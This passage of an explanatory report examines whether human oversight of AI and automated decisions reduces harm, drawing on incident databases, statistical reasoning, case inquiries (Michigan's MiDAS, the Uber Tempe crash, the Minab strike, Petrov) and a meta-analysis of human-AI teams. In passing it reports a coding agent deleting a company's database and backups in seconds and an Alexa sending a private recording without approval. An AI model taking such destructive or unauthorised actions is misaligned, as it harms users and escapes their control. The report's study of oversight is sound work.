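All three collections depend heavily on journalism, and companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of their incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and the companies had reported 33 of them. The databases therefore miss incidents that no journalist or outside researcher noticed, and they overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. The incidents that CSET classified for the AI Incident Database include 82 from information and communication but only seven from finance and insurance, although lenders have long used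 automated scoring. Wrongly refused loans are harder for outsiders to notice than a chatbot's strange answers, which users can easily photograph and share. Usually only the applicant sees the refusal, and does not understand the reason for it.

### How researchers code who decided

Two people at CSET independently assign each incident to one of CSET's three autonomy levels, colleagues review the result, and a random selection goes through another quality check. MIT uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database by risk and harm. MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that the reports vary in quality and detail.

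Allmendinger and colleagues also used language models to code their 9,001 incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 coded all of them and had to support every label with a quotation, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth. The researchers' codebook uses the OECD's four levels of autonomy, plus "unknown". The coder identifies the act that caused the harm and asks who stood between that act and the people harmed. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, and an organization counts only if a person reviews each case. A welfare agency that automatically suspends every payment scoring above a cutoff is therefore out of the loop, even though its staff chose the cutoff.

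On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The paper analyzes what companies tell investors, so it does not report a separate kappa for autonomy or the share of incidents at each autonomy level. The dataset does include the autonomy labels, and the codebook is still useful for defining the levels.

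Wang and colleagues coded only two levels of autonomy, because news reports rarely mention details such as whether an agent needed approval or ran in the background. Autonomy is low if the user leads or shares the work and takes part in every step. It is high if the agent makes and carries out decisions by itself, while the user delegates the task, approves proposals or looks at the results. Two researchers separately coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on autonomy had a kappa of 0.95.

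*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of autonomy: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The level depends on the most independent action the system took in the event, regardless of how it was marketed. One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person checked all of them. The paper reports no agreement statistic because the second person could see the first labels. According to the registry's own site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a rule engine classifies each record, then a curator reviews it and gives a written reason for every change.

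These schemes can put the same event at opposite ends of the scale. Apple's software summarized news alerts about a darts semi-final as a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final had been played. Wang and colleagues count this as low autonomy. It would be human-out-of-the-loop under the codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues, because nobody reviewed the false notification before it reached readers. Wang and colleagues also count as low autonomy a case in which an Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to an acquaintance without their approval.

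Wang and colleagues measure autonomy by how much an agent does between one contact with its user and the next. A system that does very little between contacts may still act without approval, so "low autonomy" doesn't mean that a person took the final decision. High agreement between coders doesn't solve this problem, because two people can consistently apply a rule that measures something other than who decided.

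Reports often lack the facts needed to classify an incident. Daniel Atherton, who has written entries for the AI Incident Database, told TIME that reports about scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate the platforms' owner, Meta, but don't identify the tools the scammers used. The sources for 390 of the registry's 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked. A coder working from such a report may guess the level from the type of product, even though the same product can run with or without human approval.

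### What the studies found

Oversight had its own category in incident research before AI agents became common. *How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) used computational methods to derive six modes of failure from 466 incidents reported between 2013 and 2023: malfunction, misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, unresponsiveness to the situation, and misaligned values. It also linked these modes to the kinds of task the AI performed.

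Hoffmann also identified six mechanisms of harm, though different ones. Three are intentional (misuse, attacks, and systems designed to harm) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and use of a working system in the wrong setting). She derived them from more than 200 incidents that were not a random sample, then tested them on 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failures were by far the most common, accounting for 89 of the 200 (44.5 percent). In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one.

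One of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight comes from an English test that immigrants took to qualify for British visas. The testing organization used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for others, and two employees had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable, clearing none. The government canceled thousands of visas because of these results. Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably played a part, along with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first estimate. She says it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices.

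Her second example is NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of misusing opioids. The company says the score should only inform decisions. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licenses therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients with chronic pain have trouble getting medicine they need. Unlike the reviewers in the testing case, who may not have noticed the errors, a doctor may well believe a score is wrong and still not dare to overrule it.

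Neither example shows how often oversight fails compared with autonomous systems. Oversight can fail only where someone was supposed to oversee. If the testing organization had canceled results automatically, the same wrong flags would have counted only as AI failures. The 89 AI failures also do not all involve machines that decided alone, judging by the cases Hoffmann uses to explain the category. One is COMPAS, software that predicted whether American defendants would reoffend and wrongly labeled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Judges used its scores but set the sentences themselves.

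Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database as of 17 June 2026. They searched for agent products, tags and words in titles, then checked 950 candidates against the original reports. They kept 695 and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected and found another 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 agent incidents, or roughly a quarter of those in the two databases.

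Of the 695 incidents, 453 (65 percent) occurred at low autonomy and 242 (35 percent) at high autonomy. All 12 failure modes that Wang and colleagues identified occurred at both levels, but some made up a much larger share of incidents at one level than at the other. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, and one incident can belong to several modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
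|---|---|---|
| Nobody could tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| An error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| A failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Delegated authority spread to other activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Nobody could undo or repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

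Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these counts, which reflect what journalists and others documented. The third row is still informative because the difference has a clear explanation. An agent that carries out a series of actions can finish before its user has understood the first one. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. In such cases, a supervisor with a stop button has the formal power to intervene but no time to use it.

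They also argue that lowering autonomy changes the form failures take, not whether they happen. The counts don't support the second half of that claim, because the collection doesn't record how many tasks agents completed at each level of autonomy. A failure mode that occurs at both levels could still be a hundred times as frequent at one of them.

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to comparing harm across levels of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. The registry leaves out conventional models that rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so it does not cover most benefit or credit decisions. It includes security flaws that researchers found before anyone was hurt, but a record counts as "realized harm" only if a real party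 suffered a consequence.

Kumar and colleagues focus on 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action. The share with realized harm was 8 percent for both assistants and approval-gated copilots, 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. Harm seems to rise steeply once nobody has to approve what the system does.

But the groups contain different kinds of records. Across the whole registry, harm occurred in 179 of 202 records of attacks, attempted attacks and accidents, and in 5 of 285 records of vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. Vulnerability reports and demonstrations make up 92 percent of the records about assistants and about copilots, but 44 percent of those about fully autonomous systems, so almost all the records in the first two groups involve no harm. The second and third columns of this table cover the 336 records,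 and the last covers all 487.

| Autonomy group | Share that were attacks, attempts or accidents | Share with realized harm | Standardized share with realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 8% | 42% |
| Approval-gated copilot | 8% | 8% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 56% | 54% | 45% |

The standardized shares show what each group would look like if it had the same mix of record types as the whole registry. Standardizing removes most of the difference between the groups, which is a good reason to distrust the steep rise but doesn't establish that the groups are equally dangerous. The copilot figure depends on only one or two attacks and one or two accidents, and Kumar and colleagues say such small numbers do not support an inference.

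The overall share of records with realized harm also depends on which sources are included. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise the share from 24 to 40 percent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

These percentages are the share of published records in which somebody was harmed, so even precise figures would not show when human oversight reduces harm. A system that fails once in a billion actions and always does harm when it fails would score 100 percent.

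### Why the counts can't show that machines fail more often

To compare machine and human final decisions, one needs to know how many decisions each made. This number is the exposure, and for cars the miles driven can supply it. None of the incident collections has it. The following invented figures show how much it matters:

| Who takes the final decision | Decisions | Harmful errors | Harmful errors per million decisions | Harmful errors that reach a database |
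|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90 million | 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Person, advised by a machine | 10 million | 200 | 20 | 4 |

The machines cause 900 of the 1,100 harmful errors, or 82 percent, because they make nine times as many decisions as people do. Each machine decision is only half as likely to do harm as a person's. An organization concerned with total harm should care about the 900 errors, but it can't tell from that count whether putting people in charge of those decisions would help. At the human rate, the same 90 million decisions would produce 1,800 harmful errors.

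The last column adds the effect of news coverage, assuming that one in ten harmful machine errors reaches a database but only one in fifty harmful errors where a person made the final decision, perhaps because computer errors make better news stories. The machines' share of recorded incidents rises to 96 percent. Dividing the recorded incidents by the exposure data would give 1 per million for machines and 0.4 for people, which would suggest that machines are more dangerous when the opposite is true. Exposure data alone is therefore not enough to compare the two. Real coverage could also be skewed the other way, and nobody has measured it.

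Incident collections also leave out most of what a reviewer does. If a caseworker clears a wrong fraud flag, the case almost never becomes news. If a radiologist dismisses a tumor that the software marked correctly, the patient is harmed, but this would probably not be AI harm under CSET's definition, because the software was correct. The databases therefore contain mostly errors that reviewers missed, which makes oversight look worse than it is, but they also omit errors that reviewers introduced.

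Finally, machines and people handle different cases. Suppose a lender's software decides the straightforward 90 percent of loan applications and gets 1 percent of them wrong. It passes the difficult remainder to loan officers, who get 10 percent wrong. The officers' error rate is ten times the software's, but if the software would have got 20 percent of the difficult applications wrong, the officers are halving the errors on them.

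The difference can also make autonomous systems look worse, since many of them move through the physical world, where a mistake is more likely to hurt someone. In the registry, 43 of the 44 records of vehicles, robots and similar systems without generative AI involved realized harm, compared with 32 percent of the records of generative systems. A comparison that puts delivery robots in one group and writing assistants in the other therefore mostly measures the difference between those types of system.

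### What a credible test would need

Srivastava and Sah set out what data it would take to test whether automation makes harm more likely:

- More than 500 incidents from several fields, at least 75 of them from systems with low automation. They calculate that this would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm.
- Automation levels that experts have coded, rather than levels inferred from keywords, with a kappa above 0.75.
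- A measure of how severe each loss was. Comparing fields would also require a common scale for money, injuries and hours of downtime.
- The number of deployments from which the incidents came, so that counts can become rates.

CSET's classification of incidents in the AI Incident Database has a field for automation, contrary to the claim that most incident taxonomies, including that database's, have none. Newer collections have gone further. Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents from many fields, including 453 at low autonomy, with a kappa of 0.95. The sample is large enough, but the coding covers only agents and doesn't strictly separate human from machine final decisions. It also lacks a measure of severity and any record of exposure, which collecting more incidents in the same way would not supply.

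Researchers could instead follow every case that passes through a system and record what happened to it, rather than start from incidents. This removes the dependence on news coverage but needs a great deal of data when harm is rare. At the invented rate of 20 harmful errors per million decisions, a study would have to follow 3.75 million human decisions to find 75 errors. That is enough to detect a threefold difference, but detecting the twofold difference in the invented table would take more.

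Exposure data would not solve the problem that machines and people handle different cases. Srivastava and Sah suggest three ways around it, each using situations where something other than the difficulty of the case determined who decided. The first uses a cut-off. If a welfare agency automatically suspends benefits below €500 a month but has a caseworker review larger ones, claimants who receive €490 and €510 are probably much alike, so a difference in wrongful suspensions between them is probably due to the review. The result would hold only for benefits near €500. The second compares places that began to require human review at different times. The third uses an outside event that made automation easier, such as a cloud provider's arrival in a country, provided that the event affected harm only through automation.

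Where none of these is possible, researchers can at least calculate how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain their result. Srivastava and Sah recommend the E-value, a formula from epidemiology. If harm is RR times as likely under high automation as under low automation, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a threefold difference, this comes to about 5.4. To explain the whole difference, an unmeasured variable would have to make both high automation and harm at least 5.4 times as likely. Task difficulty or physical danger could plausibly do this in a study that mixes cars with chatbots, but much less easily in one that compares two branches of the same bank.

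A separate calculation accounts for unreported incidents by giving a range of possible results, which widens as the unreported share grows. In the invented table, 90 percent of the machines' harmful errors and 98 percent of the people's go unreported. With so many missing, the range would probably be too wide to show whether the machines or the people are safer.

Better reporting of near misses would reveal some of the errors that people catch and help investigators understand how they catch them, but it wouldn't show how often they do. Srivastava and Sah point to aviation's confidential reporting system as a model. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs that system, says its voluntary reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen in total.

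## Investigations of individual failures

An inquiry into a single failure can establish what the people involved could see, what they had the power to change and how much time they had, details that incident records usually lack. The evidence for the four cases here is uneven. US accident investigators published a full report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car, and Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its own fraud findings. The Pentagon has nearly finished an inquiry into a missile strike on an Iranian school but has published none of it. The account of why a Soviet officer dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983 comes mostly from interviews with him.

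### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and set penalties. Claimants who later sued in federal court, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, described the procedure. MiDAS compared the income claimants reported with what their employers reported, and sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account if the two didn't match. A claimant who didn't answer within ten days was found to have committed fraud. Many claimants had stopped checking their accounts because they no longer drew benefits. The penalty could be four times the amount supposedly overpaid.

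Many of the wrong findings arose because the agency spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across every week of the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other seven. Averaging gives her about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden income in every week she claimed benefits.

When MiDAS decided a case by itself, no employee saw the finding before it took effect, so only the claimant could contest it. Contesting it was hard for people who didn't know what they were accused of. A state audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In other cases the computer identified the suspected fraud and staff had "some level" of involvement, which could mean anything from a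 click to a full investigation.

The agency later re-examined both groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the count for cases that MiDAS decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for the other group, published when the agency had reviewed about half of some 28,000 cases. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final total.

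| Fraud findings | Re-examined | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final total, findings that nobody had appealed | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 | 70% |

The review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so the 93 percent is not MiDAS's error rate over all claims. The groups in the first two rows probably contained different cases, so comparing them is not good evidence that staff involvement halved the errors. According to Government Technology, the cases that MiDAS decided alone went back as far as 2007. A consultant had warned that such old cases were more complicated, partly because the agency had converted their data from an earlier system.

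A rough calculation also suggests that review alone can't explain the gap. Suppose 93 percent of the flags that staff received were wrong, the same share as among those MiDAS decided alone, and staff never cleared a guilty claimant. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5 percent, they would have had to clear about 93 of every 100 wrong flags. They would also have needed about 210,000 flags to produce 28,000 findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 fraud cases in the whole period. The cases that reached staff were therefore probably stronger to begin with.

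Some of the reversed findings may have been correct. The agency attributed 72 percent of the reversals in the staff group to wage averaging, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. It reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often failed to do so, and some people who had hidden income may therefore have been cleared.

The same figure helps explain why staff involvement failed to correct so many bad findings. An employee who accepted the averaged wages would reach the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully she read the file. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Rereading the file would not have prevented those findings, but a phone call before the decision might have prevented some of them.

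In August 2015, the agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically and had trained staff make them instead. It refunded $20.8 million after its review, and the University of Michigan (2024) describes a later settlement of $20 million with people who had sued.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was expected to take over if the car made a mistake, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

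According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It kept changing its classification of her. According to *Blind Spot*, each change reset its record of her movement, so it didn't recognize that she was walking into the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. At 1.2 seconds, it registered that a collision was imminent.

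By then gentle braking could not have prevented the crash, and Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically. Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. The system alerted Vasquez about a fifth of a second before the impact.

The alert therefore came too late to help the operator, but she didn't need it to see the road. At 40 miles per hour, the car covered about 100 meters in 5.6 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop from that speed in roughly 50 meters. It is less certain when a person could have seen Herzberg in the dark than when the car's sensors detected her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

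Vasquez was looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction by the phone as the probable cause. Boredom may also have contributed, although she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, and the research Bainbridge cited found that even motivated people lose concentration after half an hour.

It also faulted Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber had also removed automatic protections from the car, which left one operator's attention as the main defense against the software's mistakes.

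### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can become a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure as the person nearest to it, despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology and the organization behind it.

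The legal aftermath in Tempe fits the idea in one respect, which is that only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The next year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody was criminally charged for the decisions to disable emergency braking and to put one operator in each car.

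The concept fits less well on the question of control, because Vasquez had a working brake pedal and, if the NTSB is right, probably enough time to use it. An operator who kept her eyes on the road and got an alert a fifth of a second before a crash would be a much clearer example. Vasquez can reasonably bear some of the blame. The concept applies to her mainly because the criminal case addressed her part in the crash but not Uber's.

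Two other facts weaken the comparison. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so the company did not escape all consequences. A criminal court also decides whether a defendant committed an offense, while an accident inquiry can divide responsibility among everyone involved. The NTSB did divide it, although it put the operator's inattention first. One prosecution can't show that blame generally falls on operators. That would require comparing many failures in which both an operator and a company made mistakes.

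### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts differ, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a reported plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that they were still unpublished. Public knowledge of the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

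Those officials' account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and US intelligence still listed the site as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the compound by 2017. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) analyzed images from December 2025 that show people in front of the building. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

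The old classification then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for military planners. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in earlier conflicts, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why.

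Another check, review by teams that specialize in preventing civilian harm, had recently disappeared. These reviews had become routine, though no rule required them. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the school.

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Both statements can be true even though the recommendation was wrong, because a system that works as designed will still produce a wrong output from a false record. This report counts that as an algorithm failure. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind each target. That suggests such a check was feasible, but doesn't establish that the company had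 promised one.

Anthropic's part in the Minab strike is less clear. Military Times' "Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push" (2026) reported that Maven used the company's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike.

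Most of the evidence that a person made the final decision is general. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus gave his opinion that a person made the final call on the school. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon has not said who approved it, what that person saw or how long they had. The "several minutes" in the officials' account refer to preparing the list, not to the time that person had.

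A United Nations fact-finding mission was harsher than the officials. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it found that the United States had acted recklessly and had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Washington had not answered the mission's requests for information, and the White House and State Department rejected the report.

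Legal scholars also criticized the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the war-crime finding. Rona thinks the mission could have made a stronger case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). The officials and the mission differ over what the Americans knew and how culpable they were, but both describe an attack that went ahead without adequate checks that the building was still military.

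Former military officials have blamed people rather than AI, because people maintained the stale data. But the same record misled the software and, if they saw nothing else, the people who approved its output. Human approval offers little protection when the person and the machine rely on the same wrong data. The 2019 note could have exposed the mistake, but it was in the wrong database.

### Petrov and the false missile alarm

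Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command center near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov, whose job was to assess the warning, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. They could have passed the warning up to the leaders with the power to retaliate.

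Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm, explained his reasons years later, notably to David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. The operators who checked the satellite images could not see a launch. Ground radar showed nothing either, but it would have detected real missiles only later in their flight, and he had only a few minutes to decide. He said he was never certain that he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

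Petrov had evidence from outside the part of the system that had failed, unlike an approver in Minab with only an outdated record. He also had good reason to expect an error. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and a real attack comes once every thousand years. About 99 percent of its alarms are then false, so an officer who wants to be right as often as possible should doubt an alarm unless other evidence strongly supports it. A reviewer with the same aim, given a list on which nearly every target is correct, should accept each target unless other evidence strongly contradicts it.

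A false override could have been disastrous too. If the missiles had been real, Petrov's report would have shortened the already brief time the Soviet leadership had to respond. His case shows that a person can correct a dangerous machine error within minutes, but people remember it because he was right. It doesn't show how often other officers in his position would have been right.

Petrov also did not make the final decision on whether to launch. People who credit him with preventing a nuclear war must assume that his superiors would have believed the warning and that the leadership would have retaliated before radar could contradict it. Both are possible, but nobody can confirm either.

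The army later reprimanded Petrov for not keeping the log properly during the alarm. He thought that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system. If so, he was in something like a moral crumple zone even though he had made the right decision.

### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries are good at finding how a failure happened, which often points to a specific remedy. Requiring a second employee to approve Michigan's fraud findings would not have helped much if both employees used averaged wages. In Tempe, an earlier alert might have brought the operator's eyes back to the road, but the software would have had to recognize the danger sooner.

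Like incident databases, investigations of individual failures are much worse at showing how often a failure happens, because most begin only after someone has been harmed. According to O'Connor, the United States and Israel had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month. We can't infer from the strike on the school how many of the other targets were also wrong. Michigan's review comes closer to providing a failure rate than the other three cases because the agency re-examined tens of thousands of findings.

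Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the result afterwards, more than from whether a person or a machine decides. Systematic checks would supply the missing rates. They might also reveal an outdated database before it leads to another strike, though they would not have protected the children in Minab.

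An inquiry also can't observe what would have happened under a different arrangement. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. That is useful evidence about this crash, but a change that prevents one crash can cause others. It is unclear whether a civilian-harm team would have questioned the target in Minab. Removing the AI would not necessarily have prevented the strike either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, using almost no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because of a misidentification.

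Experiments on automation bias avoid this difficulty because researchers can give the same wrong output to people working under different conditions. Michigan could have come close to this without an experiment. Its agency moved from automatic to staff decisions in August 2015, so it could have re-examined similar cases from just before and just after the change by the same standard. It would also have had to include the people whom staff cleared, because fraud findings alone leave out the errors that staff caught.

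## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Researchers can give the same kind of case to people working alone, to an AI working alone, and to people working with the AI. They can then tell whether the AI improves the people's work and whether the people improve the AI's. Someone deciding whether to add a human reviewer needs to know whether people improve the AI's work, and researchers can't determine that without measuring the AI alone.

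### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, and the 74 that met the criteria reported 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes, one for each comparison.

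One experiment might count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in predicted house prices. To put them on a common scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean of the combination − mean of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. A positive g means the combination did better than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the combination was about 2.3 points less accurate.

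The main baseline was either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better on average in each experiment. The combinations of people and AI did worse than this baseline on average, with a g of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The combinations did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Both results can hold because AI help can improve people's work without bringing it up to the AI's own level. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies with such gains. They found no such signs for the main result.

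Their supplement also compares the combinations with the AI alone, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight. The average g was 0.30, but the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The effect depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with:

| Combination compared with | All 370 effect sizes | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
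| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |

(Some cells describe the same comparison but differ slightly because each row comes from a separate statistical model.)

On average, adding a person to a weaker AI greatly improved the results, while adding one to a stronger AI made them worse. The experiments were very different, though, and there were many exceptions. Of 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the combination beat the AI alone in 165 and beat both the AI and the people in 140.

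The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose among options or give a number, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27, from 336 effect sizes). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did better on average (g = 0.19, from 34 effect sizes). The gain on creative tasks is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. Most oversight involves decision tasks, such as approving a loan or confirming a fraud flag.

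### Fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds

One of the studies in the meta-analysis used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Participants saw the AI's prediction for each case and then gave their own answer. Two of the tasks had opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
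| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, people alone got 45 wrong, people with the AI got 31 wrong, and the AI alone got 27 wrong. The AI's help prevented 14 mistakes, but letting people make the final decision added four compared with using the AI alone.

A rough calculation shows why it was so hard for them to help. Suppose that the people and the AI make mistakes independently. A person who is right 55 percent of the time then correctly judges about 15 of the 27 reviews that the AI gets wrong, and misjudges about 33 of those it gets right. If she tosses a coin to settle these roughly 48 disagreements, she introduces more than twice as many errors as she corrects. To reduce the number of errors, she would have to override the AI's wrong answers at more than 2.2 times the rate at which she overrides its right ones. Someone who does little better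 than guessing at the task itself probably can't do that.

With the birds, a person is right about 22 of the AI's 27 mistakes and wrong about 14 of the pictures that it classified correctly. Here, even settling disagreements by coin toss would remove more errors than it added, but it would not raise accuracy to 90 percent. To reach that, the person must keep her own answer in at least 17 of the 22 disagreements where she is right and accept the AI's in at least 9 of the 14 where it is right. If the independence assumption is roughly correct, the participants had a good sense of when to trust the AI.

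That fits Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed explanation that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the algorithm. Malone makes the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis recorded how well people performed but not how well they judged when to rely on the algorithm.

### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

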